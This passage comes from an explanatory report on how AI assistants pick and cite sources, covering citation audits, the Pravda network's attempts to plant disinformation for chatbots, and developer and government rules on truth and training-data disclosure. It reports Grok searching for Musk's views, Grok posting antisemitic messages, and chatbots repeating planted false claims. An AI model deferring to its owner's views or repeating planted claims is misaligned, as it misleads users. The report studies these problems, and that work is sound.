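| Encyclopedias and reference works | about 10% | about 10% | 27.3% |
| News | 1.7% | 2.4% | 7.2% |

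A user of the OpenAI model would get far more material from editors and far less from the public. These percentages come from a developer interface and an older model, so they may not hold for ChatGPT's website.

AI assistants often favour sites owned by the companies that make them. Google's AI Overviews cite YouTube and google.com more often than ordinary Google results include them. *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* (2026) reports that 24.4 percent of the citations from Baidu's assistant went to Baidu's own sites. The equivalent shares were 25.9 percent for ByteDance and 14.2 percent for Tencent. These shares were 6 to 14 times the study's baseline. The companies may have built in a preference, or their assistants may have better access to these sites. Baijiahao, Baidu's publishing platform, appeared only in citations from Baidu's assistant, which fits either explanation.

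Auditors disagree about whether AI products cite worse sources than ordinary search. Xu and his co-authors ran 55,393 trending queries in March and April 2026 and scored websites from 0 to 1 with a published credibility index. Pages cited by AI Overviews averaged 0.732, compared with 0.611 for the first page of ordinary results, although earlier research had found the reverse. Grossman's team asked what members of Congress and their challengers were known for. Sites with questionable ratings accounted for 10.6 percent of ordinary results, compared with 11.4 percent for AI Overviews and 15.0 percent for Gemini.

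The difference between 10.6 and 11.4 percent is small, so the two audits conflict less than they seem to. Neither could rate every source. The index covered 60 percent of the pages that AI Overviews cited and 49 percent of the ordinary results. A small human-rights group's site would probably have no rating, so citing its list of the dead would not affect a system's results.

Some publishers are missing from AI citations because they block crawlers. Grossman and colleagues found 21 well-known publishers, including Reuters, the BBC and the New York Times, that Google Search and AI Overviews both cited regularly but Gemini never did. All 21 blocked Google-Extended, the robots.txt setting that governs the use of a site's content in Gemini. AI Overviews also cited sites with this block less often than ordinary search did. Google says the setting doesn't affect AI Overviews, and the researchers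 couldn't explain the difference.

*Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern with questions taken from BBC articles published the same day. Grok 4 cited the BBC in 28.5 percent of its answers, GPT-5 in 0.2 percent and Claude 4.5 Sonnet in none. Claude still got 90.4 percent of the multiple-choice questions right, so it must usually have found the facts elsewhere. The researchers think the differences probably reflect how far each company complies with the BBC's restrictions and how well it searches.

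For questions in Hindi, the six chatbots cited English Wikipedia more than any Hindi news outlet, and their accuracy was 79 percent, compared with 89 to 91 percent in the other languages. One question asked what share of the world's merchant sailors are Indian. The BBC's Hindi article gave 7 percent, but chatbots relied on English-language sources that gave 10 to 12 percent. The grading treated the BBC's figure as correct, so an answer that faithfully reported another source counted as an error.

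*News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems* (Yang, 2025), the largest count of news citations, analysed 366,087 citations of all kinds in answers to real users' questions. Only 9 percent went to news outlets, and a few outlets received a large share of those. OpenAI's models cited Reuters most often, Perplexity's cited the BBC, and Google's cited indiatimes.com. Models from all three companies favoured outlets that Democratic voters share on Twitter and rarely cited outlets with low quality ratings. When users chose between two answers, neither the political leaning nor the quality of the cited news significantly affected their choice, so user ratings are unlikely to correct a poor choice of sources.

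### Tests by journalists

In March 2025, Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism tested whether AI search tools credit the right publisher, which counting links doesn't show. The researchers chose ten articles from each of 20 publishers, gave eight tools an excerpt from each article, and asked for the headline, publisher, date and web address. Each of the 1,600 queries had only one correct answer.

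Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem* reports that the AI search tools it tested usually guessed when they couldn't identify an article, and that paid versions gave confidently wrong answers more often than free ones. Several tools invented links or cited copies on other sites. Licensing deals with publishers didn't guarantee accurate citations. The researchers had picked excerpts that Google could find within its first three results, so the test doesn't show that Google is better in general. Few users would paste in an excerpt and ask who published it, but the results suggest that citation counts can credit a site that only reprinted a story.

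The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, and the BBC tested AI assistants on more typical questions about the news. The EBU's *Largest study of its kind shows AI assistants misrepresent news content* (2025) reports that 22 broadcasters in 18 countries took part, in 14 languages. Journalists reviewed the answers and found at least one significant problem in 45 percent of them. MediaPost's *AI Assistants Provide Answers Full Of Errors, Study Says* reports that 31 percent had serious sourcing problems, such as missing or misleading attributions, and 20 percent contained invented details or outdated information. Gemini did worst, with significant problems in 76 percent of its answers, mostly because of poor sourcing.

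DW reports that more than half the answers in an earlier BBC study, from February 2025, had significant problems. EBU and BBC researchers see some improvement but warn that the two studies aren't directly comparable. The broadcasters have a stake in the result, because assistants use their journalism and compete for their audience. Their journalists are well placed to notice a distorted report, but reviewers without that stake might have judged fewer problems significant.

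Accuracy has since improved on at least some news questions. In February 2026, the four best chatbots in Suzgun's test correctly answered more than 90 percent of multiple-choice questions about that day's news. In a later check, scores fell by 11 to 22 percentage points when the chatbots had to answer without being given options. More than 70 percent of the errors occurred because the chatbot found the wrong source or nothing useful.

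### Reddit and Grokipedia

Academic audits take months to publish, so companies that track citations commercially are usually the first to report sudden changes. Klonick and DiResta take their figures for Reddit's decline in August 2026 from one such company, Promptwatch. Reddit's share of ChatGPT's search citations began to fall on August 8, the day ChatGPT changed how it splits a question into several searches. The share dropped below 1 percent on August 14 and averaged 0.52 percent through August 17, down from 3.83 percent before the decline.

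The timing makes the change in searching a plausible cause, but OpenAI may have changed other things that week. Klonick and DiResta don't give the number or type of questions behind the percentages. A site's share can also fall because an assistant cites other sites more, though that alone could hardly explain a drop this large.

Promptwatch sells analytics to businesses that want AI systems to mention them, so alarming changes are good for its business. Commercial estimates in general also warrant caution. Pagadala (2026), in *User First Intelligence*, compared two analytics platforms' estimates of monthly visits to the same new section of a telecommunications company's website and found that they differed by a factor of 7.5 to 27. But across 12 sections of the site, the platforms agreed on which of two sections had more visits in 60 of 66 pairs. If AI citation trackers behave like these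 estimates of visits, a steep fall within one company's series is more believable than the exact share before or after it.

The evidence that Grokipedia stopped updating is easier to check, because the site shows the edits its readers suggest. DiResta and Ronald Robertson studied more than 34,000 pages with over 225,000 suggestions. The site's AI used to take about three minutes to decide on a typical suggestion, but the researchers found no decisions for more than three months after April 24. More than 13,000 suggestions were waiting for review. The site still described SpaceX as private after it went public, and the actor Vincent Pastore as alive after he died.

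Adair (2026) reports in *Elon Musk's Grokipedia is littered with mistakes* that updates resumed in late September. Adair, a journalist, found 32 errors in Grokipedia's article about him, and another article that mixed up his life with that of a baseball player of the same name.

The evidence about Grokipedia's influence is weaker. Klonick and DiResta cite an estimate that AI systems have cited it about 356,000 times, most often in ChatGPT and Google's AI Mode, but they don't say over what period or how many of the citations came after the freeze. Grossman's audit had already found Gemini citing Grokipedia on politicians in December 2025, when Grokipedia was still being updated. To show that the freeze made answers worse, an auditor would have to find assistants citing Grokipedia for answers that were correct until something changed after April 24.

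### The argument about invisible source skew

Klonick and DiResta see a wider pattern in which routine decisions at AI companies about which sources to retrieve, maintain or buy gradually change what the public learns, while outsiders can't see or challenge those decisions. They call this "invisible source skew", and their third example is Google's winning bid for Spirit Airlines' internal records. They stress that nobody in these cases intended to distort anything.

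Other research gives good support to the claim that product changes can alter retrieval without users noticing. In the ChatGPT traces, GPT-5.2 ran several searches for every question, while GPT-5.3 did so in only 6 percent of runs. The number of main pages retrieved fell from about 39 to 19 per run, but the number cited barely changed, from 5.9 to 5.6. The two versions answered partly different questions, so the figures are only roughly comparable. Still, a user who looked at the links would have had little reason to suspect that the system was choosing from half as many pages.

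The word "invisible" describes the causes of the change better than its results. Citations are public, and Promptwatch noticed Reddit's fall within days, but only OpenAI can say what caused it. "Skew" is harder to justify because it implies that Reddit has a correct share of citations. Klonick and DiResta have shown that the sources changed, but not that they became worse. ChatGPT may have relied on Reddit too much before August, in which case the change was a correction.

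Their conclusion about public knowledge is an inference, because they don't compare ChatGPT's answers before and after August 14. Losing the Reddit links may have changed the answers less than you would expect from the numbers, since Google's AI Overviews, at least, used little from the forum pages they cited. An auditor who had saved complete answers to the same questions throughout August could check whether the advice changed along with the links.

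### The Pravda network

Some groups deliberately try to influence what AI systems repeat, a practice researchers call LLM grooming. The best-known case is the Pravda network. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) describes it as a group of about 150 websites that republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers. The American Sunlight Project, a nonprofit, warned in February 2025 that the network seemed to be aimed at chatbots rather than human readers.

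In March 2025, NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, published a test of ten chatbots on 15 false claims that the network had spread. The chatbots repeated the claims in 33.55 percent of answers, debunked them in 48.22 percent and gave no real response in 18.22 percent, according to infoDOCKET (2025). NewsGuard concluded that the network was influencing chatbots.

Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, found little evidence of grooming in their own small test. They argue that chatbots refer to such sites mainly because of data voids, subjects on which reliable sources have published little or nothing. If no reputable outlet has covered a rumour, a search for its details will mostly find the sites that promote it.

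NewsGuard's percentages can't show which of these explanations is right, because a chatbot that repeats a false claim might have found it on a Pravda site, read the original in Russian state media, learned it in training, or accepted it from the question itself. When Suzgun and colleagues slightly altered facts in questions about real news, the most vulnerable chatbot accepted the false premise 64 percent of the time, although no network had promoted the invented details.

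Data voids don't explain every link to Russian state-controlled media either. In the same audit, RT's Arabic site was among the main sources that GPT-4o mini cited for Arabic questions, even though the BBC had covered the same events in Arabic. RT may well have reported those events accurately, so the citations don't show whether the chatbot repeats propaganda.

The two explanations are compatible. Alyukov and colleagues mainly describe when false claims get through, while NewsGuard also draws a conclusion about the network's aims. An article in Lawfare attributes some failures to widely copied stories that fill data voids and others to deliberate attempts to corrupt AI systems. Sadeghi, who co-wrote the NewsGuard audit and now works for Alethea, still emphasises the deliberate attempts. NewsGuard and Alethea both have a commercial interest in the threat.

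A better test would compare false claims that the network published equally often but that reliable outlets covered to different degrees. If chatbots repeated only the claims without reliable coverage, blocking the network's sites would help less than publishing good reporting that assistants can access. If chatbots repeated the claims equally often regardless of coverage, the number of copies would be the more likely cause, and search systems would need to treat the 150 sites as one source.

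## Policy documents: what developers and governments tell models to believe

Audits show which sites an assistant cited at a particular time, but not what its developers intended. OpenAI and Anthropic have each published a long document on how they want their models to behave, and xAI has published system prompts (standing instructions placed ahead of every conversation) for its chatbot Grok. Governments have also begun to make rules about what models should treat as true.

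A written rule is evidence of what its authors intend, but only tests can show whether a model follows it. OpenAI and Anthropic both acknowledge that their models sometimes don't behave as intended.

### OpenAI: reliable sources and proportionate attention

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) publicly describes how the company's models should behave. For factual questions, OpenAI wants models to give "evidence-based information from reliable sources" and to emphasize the positions with the strongest scientific support. When a topic has several sides, the model should describe the significant views and "allocate attention proportionately to their level of acceptance and evidential support".

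The passage names no reliable sources and gives no test for recognising one. Acceptance and evidence can also support different answers. If several hundred websites give the ministry's figure of 12 deaths and one gives 74 with names and hospital records, 12 is more widely accepted, but 74 may have better evidence. OpenAI doesn't explain whether acceptance or evidence should count for more.

In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asks for the story of Tiananmen Square. The model should describe the protests and massacre of 1989 and mention that China censors the subject. OpenAI counts it as a violation if the model refuses to answer, or if it praises the square's cultural importance without mentioning the killings.

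OpenAI also ranks answers by correctness and confidence. A confident right answer is best, followed by a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong one. Most benchmarks don't score answers this way.

Each rule has a level of authority, which determines who can override it. Both users and the businesses that build products on OpenAI's models can change the rule on objectivity. If a business tells the model to argue against affirmative action, OpenAI considers it correct for the model to obey, even though the person chatting may not know about the instruction. Explicit instructions can also override the rule against lying.

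An interior ministry could therefore build a public information service on an OpenAI model and have it give only the figure of 12. OpenAI's usage policies might forbid this, but the company would have to enforce them, because the model isn't supposed to police the truth. The rule is stricter for ChatGPT, where third-party customisation must not introduce biases or omissions that would keep users from forming informed opinions.

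These details come from the October 27, 2025 version. OpenAI has since revised the document, but its *Model Release Notes* list no later change to the rule on reliable sources. The August 18, 2026 revision clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises, which Suzgun's audit had found that several chatbots handled poorly.

### Anthropic: evidence over official positions

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) gives official bodies less authority. It asks Anthropic's model Claude to be calibrated, meaning that its confidence in a claim should match the strength of the evidence, even when this is "in tension with the positions of official scientific or government bodies". Claude should disagree with experts when it has good reason to. The document treats deliberately vague answers given only to avoid controversy as a breach of honesty.

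According to the same document, Claude talks to so many people that nudging them all towards its own views could affect society far more than one person doing the same. Askell and colleagues therefore want it to offer balanced perspectives where relevant and to help users weigh the evidence for themselves. They don't explain exactly when stating a firm conclusion starts to count as unwelcome nudging.

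Anthropic uses the constitution in training, so it affects the model's parameters, whereas a system prompt only adds text to a conversation. In the constitution, Anthropic generally prefers good judgement to strict rules, and accepts that this makes a model's behaviour harder to predict and evaluate. For example, an auditor can't tell from a single answer whether a model is calibrated. They would need hundreds of claims made with, say, 80 percent confidence, and would have to check that about 80 percent of them were right. For disputed death tolls, there is usually no answer key.

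Anthropic gives the businesses that use its models less freedom over facts. A business can tell Claude not to discuss a subject, but it can't have Claude give false information that could deceive users. A ministry's assistant built on Claude could decline to talk about the demonstration, but it shouldn't tell people that 12 died if the evidence showed otherwise.

### xAI: suspicion of the media

xAI's prompts are much shorter and single out one kind of source. According to Fortune (2025), the prompt of May 2025 told Grok not to defer automatically to mainstream authority or media. Elon Musk, who owns xAI, then complained that Grok was "parroting legacy media". Over the July 4 weekend, the company told Grok to "assume subjective viewpoints sourced from the media are biased" and not to avoid politically incorrect claims, as PolitiFact reports. Such claims still had to be well substantiated.

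The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* reports that Grok also had to look for sources representing all parties on contentious subjects. This could help the human-rights group, which would be included alongside the ministry however many sites had reprinted the ministry's figure. Read literally, the line about bias covers viewpoints and not a newspaper's own count of the dead. But it casts suspicion only on the media, and a model might well extend that suspicion from a columnist's opinions to a reporter's facts.

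The New York Times tested Grok's answers as xAI changed its prompts. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers* reports that by July 11, answers to more than half of the questions had moved further to the right, especially on government and the economy. On social subjects such as abortion and discrimination, Grok still leaned left. In the experiments on conflicting documents, telling models to be fair did little to change their source preferences. xAI's instructions may have had more effect because they pushed in a particular direction. However, the newspaper measured the politics of the answers, so its results don't show that Grok began relying on different sources.

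Grok 4 also had a source preference that its published instructions didn't explain. When users asked about some contentious subjects, such as US immigration policy, it searched for Musk's views. By July 15, xAI had added a line requiring answers to come from Grok's "independent analysis" and not from the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok, according to Willison (2025), a programmer who follows such changes. Grok had also been giving its surname as Hitler after finding a joke about itself online. In the new prompt, xAI told Grok that outside sources on the web and X "cannot be trusted" for questions about Grok itself.

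xAI's published record of its prompts has at least one gap. xAI blamed the antisemitic messages Grok posted that July on an instruction not to fear offending politically correct people. Willison found that this instruction never appeared in the published history, which xAI updated by hand. Published prompts can therefore be incomplete evidence even of what a company intended.

### The American rule for federal purchases

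President Trump signed the executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* on July 23, 2025. It covers only the language models that federal agencies buy. On December 11, Vought (2025), the head of the White House budget office, turned the order into purchasing guidance in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*.

The order has two principles, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. A truth-seeking model puts historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity first. It must also "acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory", according to the order as quoted in Axios' *White House issues federal agency guidance against "woke" AI* (2025). Like OpenAI's rule, the definition doesn't identify any reliable source.

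Neutrality means developers must not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgments into a model's answers. GovCIO Media's *White House Releases New Guidance Expanding Federal AI Oversight* notes an exception for judgments that the user asks for or can readily see. A company might therefore be able to keep a slanted instruction about sources if it showed it to users.

Agencies had until March 11, 2026 to update their purchasing policies, and they must give employees a way to report models that break the rules, according to MeriTalk. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *In Bid to Ban "Woke AI," White House Imposes Transparency Requirements* (2025) warns that vendors could lose their contracts for violating the principles, which are written into the contracts. National security systems are exempt, though the budget office encourages them to follow the guidance. Agencies were still implementing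 the guidance in May 2026, when the Department of Energy (2026) told its contracting staff about the requirement to include both principles in all new solicitations and orders for language models.

OpenAI or Anthropic could have written the order's truth-seeking principle. But the order also names diversity, equity and inclusion as an ideology that distorts facts, and David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, has described that ideology as the order's main target. The government has decided in advance which way models are likely to be biased. The guidance is more even-handed, and Axios points out that it uses the word "woke" only when citing the order's title. How neutral the policy is in practice will depend on which complaints the agencies act on.

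### China's rules on training sources

China's Interim Measures for generative AI services, in force since August 15, 2023, require companies that serve the public to take their training data from lawful sources and to improve its truthfulness, accuracy, objectivity and diversity. They also require AI output to uphold "core socialist values".

A technical standard from February 2024 turned this into a procedure. Before a company collects text from a source, it must check the source for illegal or harmful information. If more than 5 percent of the content is illegal or harmful, the company must not collect from that source. It must check again after collecting the text. A national standard developed from this one took effect on November 1, 2025.

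The 5 percent limit applies to whole sources, much like the exclusion lists that Tilde took from European bans. Suppose the human-rights group's site has 200 pages, and Chinese censors would object to the 15 about the demonstration. That is 7.5 percent of the site, so a company would have to leave out the other 185 pages too. A state news agency that publishes thousands of routine stories could pass even if a few of them gave a false death toll, particularly since the censors wouldn't classify the official figure as harmful.

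Random sampling also makes the limit less precise than it looks. If a company checked 100 randomly chosen pages from a site where 4 percent were unacceptable, it would find six or more unacceptable pages about one time in five, and would have to reject the site even though it was within the limit. A cautious company might avoid this risk by collecting only from sources that the authorities already approve of.

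### A health question with two official answers

The differences between these texts are easier to see when two respectable public bodies disagree. Suppose a 45-year-old woman asks an assistant whether she should have a mammogram. In April 2024, the US Preventive Services Task Force, an expert panel convened by the American government, recommended a scan every two years from age 40. Britain's National Health Service was then inviting women every three years, starting at about 50. Both countries' experts had access to the same trials. Part of the disagreement is about values, because screening women in their forties prevents a small number of deaths but also causes false alarms and unnecessary treatment.

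Both bodies would presumably count as reliable sources under OpenAI's rule, so ChatGPT should describe both recommendations and the reasons for them. Under a separate rule on medical questions, it should give information without definitive advice and suggest seeing a professional where appropriate. The woman would get a fair summary without being told which recommendation to follow.

If the trials seemed to favour one recommendation, then under its constitution Claude should tell her so, with the right degree of confidence, even if this contradicted her country's health service. It should also respect her right to decide how much a false alarm would matter to her. Anthropic can give Claude more specific guidelines on medical advice, which might make it more cautious.

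xAI's prompt from July 2025 didn't mention health agencies. If Grok treated the question as controversial, it would look for sources from all parties, which might include patients' groups and clinics that sell scans. Under the May version, neither agency would get automatic deference. Grok could then give the clinics as much weight as the task force, because nothing in the instruction distinguishes a party with evidence from one with only an interest.

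A federal agency's chatbot would have to acknowledge uncertainty here, since reliable information is contradictory. Presenting the American recommendation as settled science would arguably break the government's own rule. China's rules don't address the disagreement. Pages from both bodies could enter a Chinese training corpus if their sites passed the check, and the model's answer would then depend on the rest of the corpus.

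### Four positions on whom to believe

These texts draw on four general positions, and most combine more than one. OpenAI's phrase "reliable sources" comes closest to **deferring to established institutions**. This makes most sense when the institution has evidence that a model can't get, such as the patient records in a cancer registry. Institutions also have procedures for finding and correcting mistakes, and people can hold them responsible. Anyone can easily check whether a model has deferred by comparing its answer with the institution's website.

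However, institutions can be wrong for a long time or have reasons to mislead. In March 2020, the World Health Organization (WHO) announced that Covid-19 was not airborne, and it later accepted that the virus spreads through the air. If every assistant had deferred to the WHO, they would all have given the same wrong answer. An interior ministry is also an established institution. Defenders can reply that a model should defer only when an institution holds the relevant records and has no stake in the answer, which would rule out deferring to the ministry about the demonstration. This is a good rule, but OpenAI leaves the model to judge who has a stake.

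Anthropic's constitution and, more crudely, xAI's prompts favour judging the evidence and distrusting institutional labels. An agency's recommendation only summarises its evidence, so a model that has read the studies may have better information. It can also notice new results before a committee next meets. Labels are also easy to misuse, since attaching the name of an academic journal or a well-known newspaper to a claim has made models trust it more.

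A model's idea of good evidence comes from its training data, so the filters, reprints and opt-outs that determine which claims it has seen also affect which claims it treats as plausible. Its apparently independent judgment can therefore follow the most common text in its corpus, and planted documents can mislead it as well. One defence of deferring to official positions is that they are themselves evidence, so a model should depart from them only when it can show the user why. That rule works fairly well for mammograms, because the trials are public, but badly for the demonstration, where the hospital records may be secret and the model has little to judge except who is making the claim.

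The case for presenting competing views is stronger when people disagree about values as well as facts. No study can determine how many false alarms are worth one life saved, and a company has no particular authority to decide this for millions of women. Showing both sides also limits the damage if the model weights its sources wrongly.

But this can reward people who dispute things in bad faith. A ministry can turn a documented massacre into a controversy just by denying it, and tobacco companies used doubt about the dangers of smoking in much the same way. OpenAI's answer is to give each view attention in proportion to its support, which prevents the crudest kind of false balance but brings back the problem of measuring support. For the demonstration, an assistant could avoid some of this by reporting how each source arrived at its number. A user who learns that the ministry gave no names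 and that the group listed 74 people, hospital by hospital, can make a reasonable judgement without the assistant saying which number is right.

The American and Chinese rules both let governments set limits, though the limits are very different. Someone has to decide what assistants may present as true, and a few companies now do so with little outside control. Citizens can vote out a democratic government or challenge its rules in court, but they have no vote on who runs OpenAI. Public rules also apply to every company equally, so none loses customers by being more careful than its competitors.

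The obvious objection is that governments are parties to many of these disputes. A government that killed demonstrators would have a motive and the legal power to keep the higher death toll out of training data. Supporters can reply that governments should regulate only how models handle disagreement, not what they conclude. That principle would allow a duty to acknowledge contradictory evidence but rule out a ban on sources that contradict the state. I think this safeguard depends on the courts that enforce it, and the American order shows how easily a procedural rule can be aimed at a political target.

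### Do models follow the rules?

OpenAI has tested its own models against the Model Spec. Guo and Wolfe (2026), in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, describe 596 short conversations that cover 225 specific requirements. GPT-5 Thinking graded each response from 1 to 7, using the Spec and a short note on what compliance meant in that case. The researchers counted a response as compliant only if the median of five grades was 6 or 7.

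| Model | Compliant responses |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 72% |
| o3 | 80% |
| GPT-5 Instant | 82% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 89% |
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 84% |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 87% |

The newer models clearly do better than GPT-4o, but the test favours them somewhat, because OpenAI changed the Spec after training the older ones. The grader also gave its highest marks to its own model. People checked the grading notes against sample responses, which reduces this problem but does not remove it. Guo and Wolfe advise against taking the absolute scores too seriously.

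The test provides little evidence about how models handle sources in particular. It has 596 prompts for 225 requirements, an average of fewer than three each. Most of the prompts are simple, everyday requests, and the researchers plan to add more cases with tools later. A model could therefore score 89 percent and still choose badly among live search results.

*SpecEval* (2025), an independent study of several developers, uses one model to judge whether another follows a published specification. It first takes the specification and both models from the same company, then uses specifications and judges from other companies. It found compliance gaps of up to 20 percent between providers. Outside judges help show whether a company's own model grades too generously, although judges from different companies may still miss the same problems.

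OpenAI also tested GPT-5 for political bias in October 2025, again with GPT-5 Thinking as the grader. *OpenAI wants to stop ChatGPT from validating users' political views* reports that neutral or slightly slanted questions produced little bias, emotionally charged ones produced a moderate amount, and strongly worded liberal questions had the largest effect. These differences matter for the Model Spec because OpenAI wants factual answers to stay the same however a user phrases the question. The article also criticises OpenAI for not clearly explaining how it wrote and classified the questions, which makes the result hard for outsiders to evaluate.

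Researchers could test OpenAI's rule on reliable sources directly by adapting the experiments with swapped names to check whether a model favours the source with better access to the facts or just the more famous one. Anthropic's rule is harder to test because researchers would need cases in which Claude's answer contradicted an official body and later evidence showed which was right. Old disputes, such as the one over airborne Covid-19, are unsuitable because the model's training data already includes their outcomes. Researchers would have to record Claude's answers to current disputes and wait for evidence that settles them.

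## Transparency tests: disclosure rules and tracing answers to data

Suppose the human-rights group wants to know whether OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra, a September 2026 model, on the group's list of 74 names. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) sets out how much a developer could reveal. The developer could describe its data in words, say whether a particular document is in the data when asked, share a sample, or open the whole dataset.

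Current laws mostly require developers only to describe their data, and outsiders can rarely verify those descriptions. A model can memorise a page without reproducing it, so failing to extract the 74 names would prove little. Outsiders who suspect that a developer has omitted something also need to know what to test for.

### What the EU requires

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, using the form in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025). Developers must name their crawlers and any large public datasets they used. For pages they crawled themselves, they must list the top 10 percent of domains by amount of content scraped. Small and medium-sized companies must list the top 5 percent or 1,000 domains, whichever is lower.

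A large developer that crawled 20 million domains would have to list two million of them. The listed sites would probably supply most of the text, but a volunteer group's site is unlikely to be among them. The Commission recommends, but does not require, that developers tell rightsholders on request whether they used an unlisted domain.

The list also doesn't cover pages that a developer got from someone else's public dataset. A developer that takes all its web text from Common Crawl has to name Common Crawl but doesn't have to name any domains. Bertuzzi (2025) reports in *EU’s core data-disclosure requirement for AI models sparks confusion* that it was unclear how to measure a domain's size for the ranking and whether to rank text, images and other media separately.

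The Commission doesn't require developers to disclose most of what determines a source's weight, including the exact mix of sources. Developers report the amount of text as one of three ranges, and the middle range runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens. The questions about filtering cover illegal content but not quality filters, which select data to make a model more capable. For licensed data, developers tick a box and give the type of media, but they don't have to name the publishers.

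Open Future's *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough* criticizes the Commission for replacing its proposed precise figures with broad ranges. The mandatory questions also don't cover documents that a model retrieves while answering. A summary would therefore not have to report changes like the fall in Reddit's share of ChatGPT's citations.

The duty to publish began on August 2, 2025, but developers have until August 2, 2027 to comply for models that were already on the market when the duty began. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces the rules, gained its powers on August 2, 2026. Martino Lena's *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims* (2026) explains that the office can demand documents, run its own evaluations and request corrective measures. Fines can reach 3 percent of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

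According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the office sent its first formal requests on August 24. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the Commission asked more than 30 companies how they comply with copyright rules, and contacted developers that hadn't published a summary. The office may check whether a developer has filled in the form correctly, but it won't check whether a particular work is in the training data, so its review wouldn't settle the group's question.

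### What developers have filed

OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports more than 10 trillion tokens of text and names Common Crawl as a source. The form asks for domain names, but OpenAI lists only types of site, such as academic repositories, government resources and "region-specific portals". The description of the pages OpenAI crawled mentions government and institutional content but not news, though the "general-interest" material could include news. A reader therefore can't tell whether OpenAI's crawler collected the agency's story, the ministry's press release, or neither.

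OpenAI says its crawling ran from roughly March 2013 to May 2026, but the company was founded in December 2015. The earlier dates may refer to someone else's crawl or to the age of the pages.

OpenAI does disclose one rule about sources. It uses the US Trade Representative's list of notorious piracy sites as a signal when deciding which websites to exclude. Like Tilde, it relies partly on a government's judgement of websites, though this list concerns copyright, not accuracy.

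The summary for Bielik, a Polish model, is more specific in places. Its developers mention Polish and EU legal and administrative texts and the Silesian and Kashubian Wikipedias. But they built Bielik by modifying a model from the French company Mistral, and a developer that modifies a model only has to describe the data it added. To learn about the rest, a reader has to look for Mistral's own summary.

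In *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) graded Bielik's summary and four other early ones. They checked up to 242 details in each, such as whether the developer had filled in a field and whether the answer was clear. Apertus, from a Swiss public initiative, scored 92.9 percent for transparency. A document for Microsoft's Phi-4 scored 33.3 percent, though the researchers weren't sure that Microsoft meant it as the required summary. In the field for whether Microsoft had trained on public data, the answer was that the company "follows all relevant laws and regulations pertaining to personal information".

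A good grade doesn't always mean that readers learn much about the sources. The summary for Bria 3.2, an image model trained only on licensed data, got an A for usefulness. The form requires little information about licensed data, and the researchers scored only the questions that applied.

In January 2026, the researchers found no summaries from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Mistral or xAI. AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency*, a tracker that continues their work, later counted 80 summaries and another 46 models that seemed to need one. Small or open developers got most of the best grades. GPT-6 Astra got a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness, and Claude Fable 5.1 got a C and a D+.

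By August 7, no developer had named the specific websites it crawled, according to AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026). Most named Common Crawl but did not say which of its crawls they had used. The choice of crawl matters because independent public broadcasters have nearly disappeared from the recent English crawls.

The form also collects little information about the sources that people consult during post-training. Tom's Guide's *Claude AI training leak reveals trusted and banned websites* describes a spreadsheet, reportedly from the data-labelling company Surge AI, that listed which websites workers should use or avoid when they helped train Claude. The choice of sources was explicit, but outsiders could check it only because someone had left the spreadsheet in an open Google Drive folder.

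### California's law

California enacted its own training-data law, AB 2013, in September 2024, effective January 1, 2026. It applies to developers of generative AI, with exemptions for systems used in security, aircraft operation and national defence, according to AGORA's *California AB 2013 (AI Training Data)*. Developers must publish a "high-level summary" covering twelve subjects, including where the data came from, how they acquired it and whether it contains copyrighted or personal material. They must also describe how they cleaned or filtered the data, which goes further than the EU's form. But the law doesn't require a list of domains, and a general answer about filtering seems to be enough.

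OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all published their documents by the deadline. The law firm Goodwin (2026) describes OpenAI's as a short summary that touches on all twelve subjects and Anthropic's as more structured. *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide* (Orr, 2026) notes that OpenAI lists public internet sources, licensed datasets, synthetic data, and data from users and human labellers. Almost any large developer could write the same list, and neither the ministry nor the human-rights group can learn from it whether OpenAI used its site.

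The law sets no specific penalty and no means of enforcement, according to the law firm Davis+Gilbert. xAI still sued to overturn it, arguing that it forces the company to reveal trade secrets and to speak against its will. A federal court rejected the challenge in March 2026, and xAI is appealing.

### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and other universities compile, scores companies out of 100 on how much they disclose. The average was about 40 in the December 2025 edition, down from 58 in 2024. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image company Midjourney scored 14 each. The researchers changed the questions and added companies between the two editions, so the drop doesn't simply mean that companies became more secretive. As Orr notes, training data was among the subjects companies disclosed least about, especially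 how they acquired it and what it contained.

The index makes companies comparable, but Shen and colleagues object that it's unclear what each disclosure is supposed to achieve. A company can also do well on one test of transparency and badly on another. IBM scored high in the index, but the AI Accountability Lab couldn't find EU summaries for four of the company's Granite models.

### The same list, opposite majorities

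Even a complete list of domains wouldn't show how much each source counts. Suppose two developers both list the news agency's site, which has 1,000 passages giving 12 deaths, and a large human-rights archive, which has 400 passages giving 74. Their filters and repetitions differ:

| | Developer A | Developer B |
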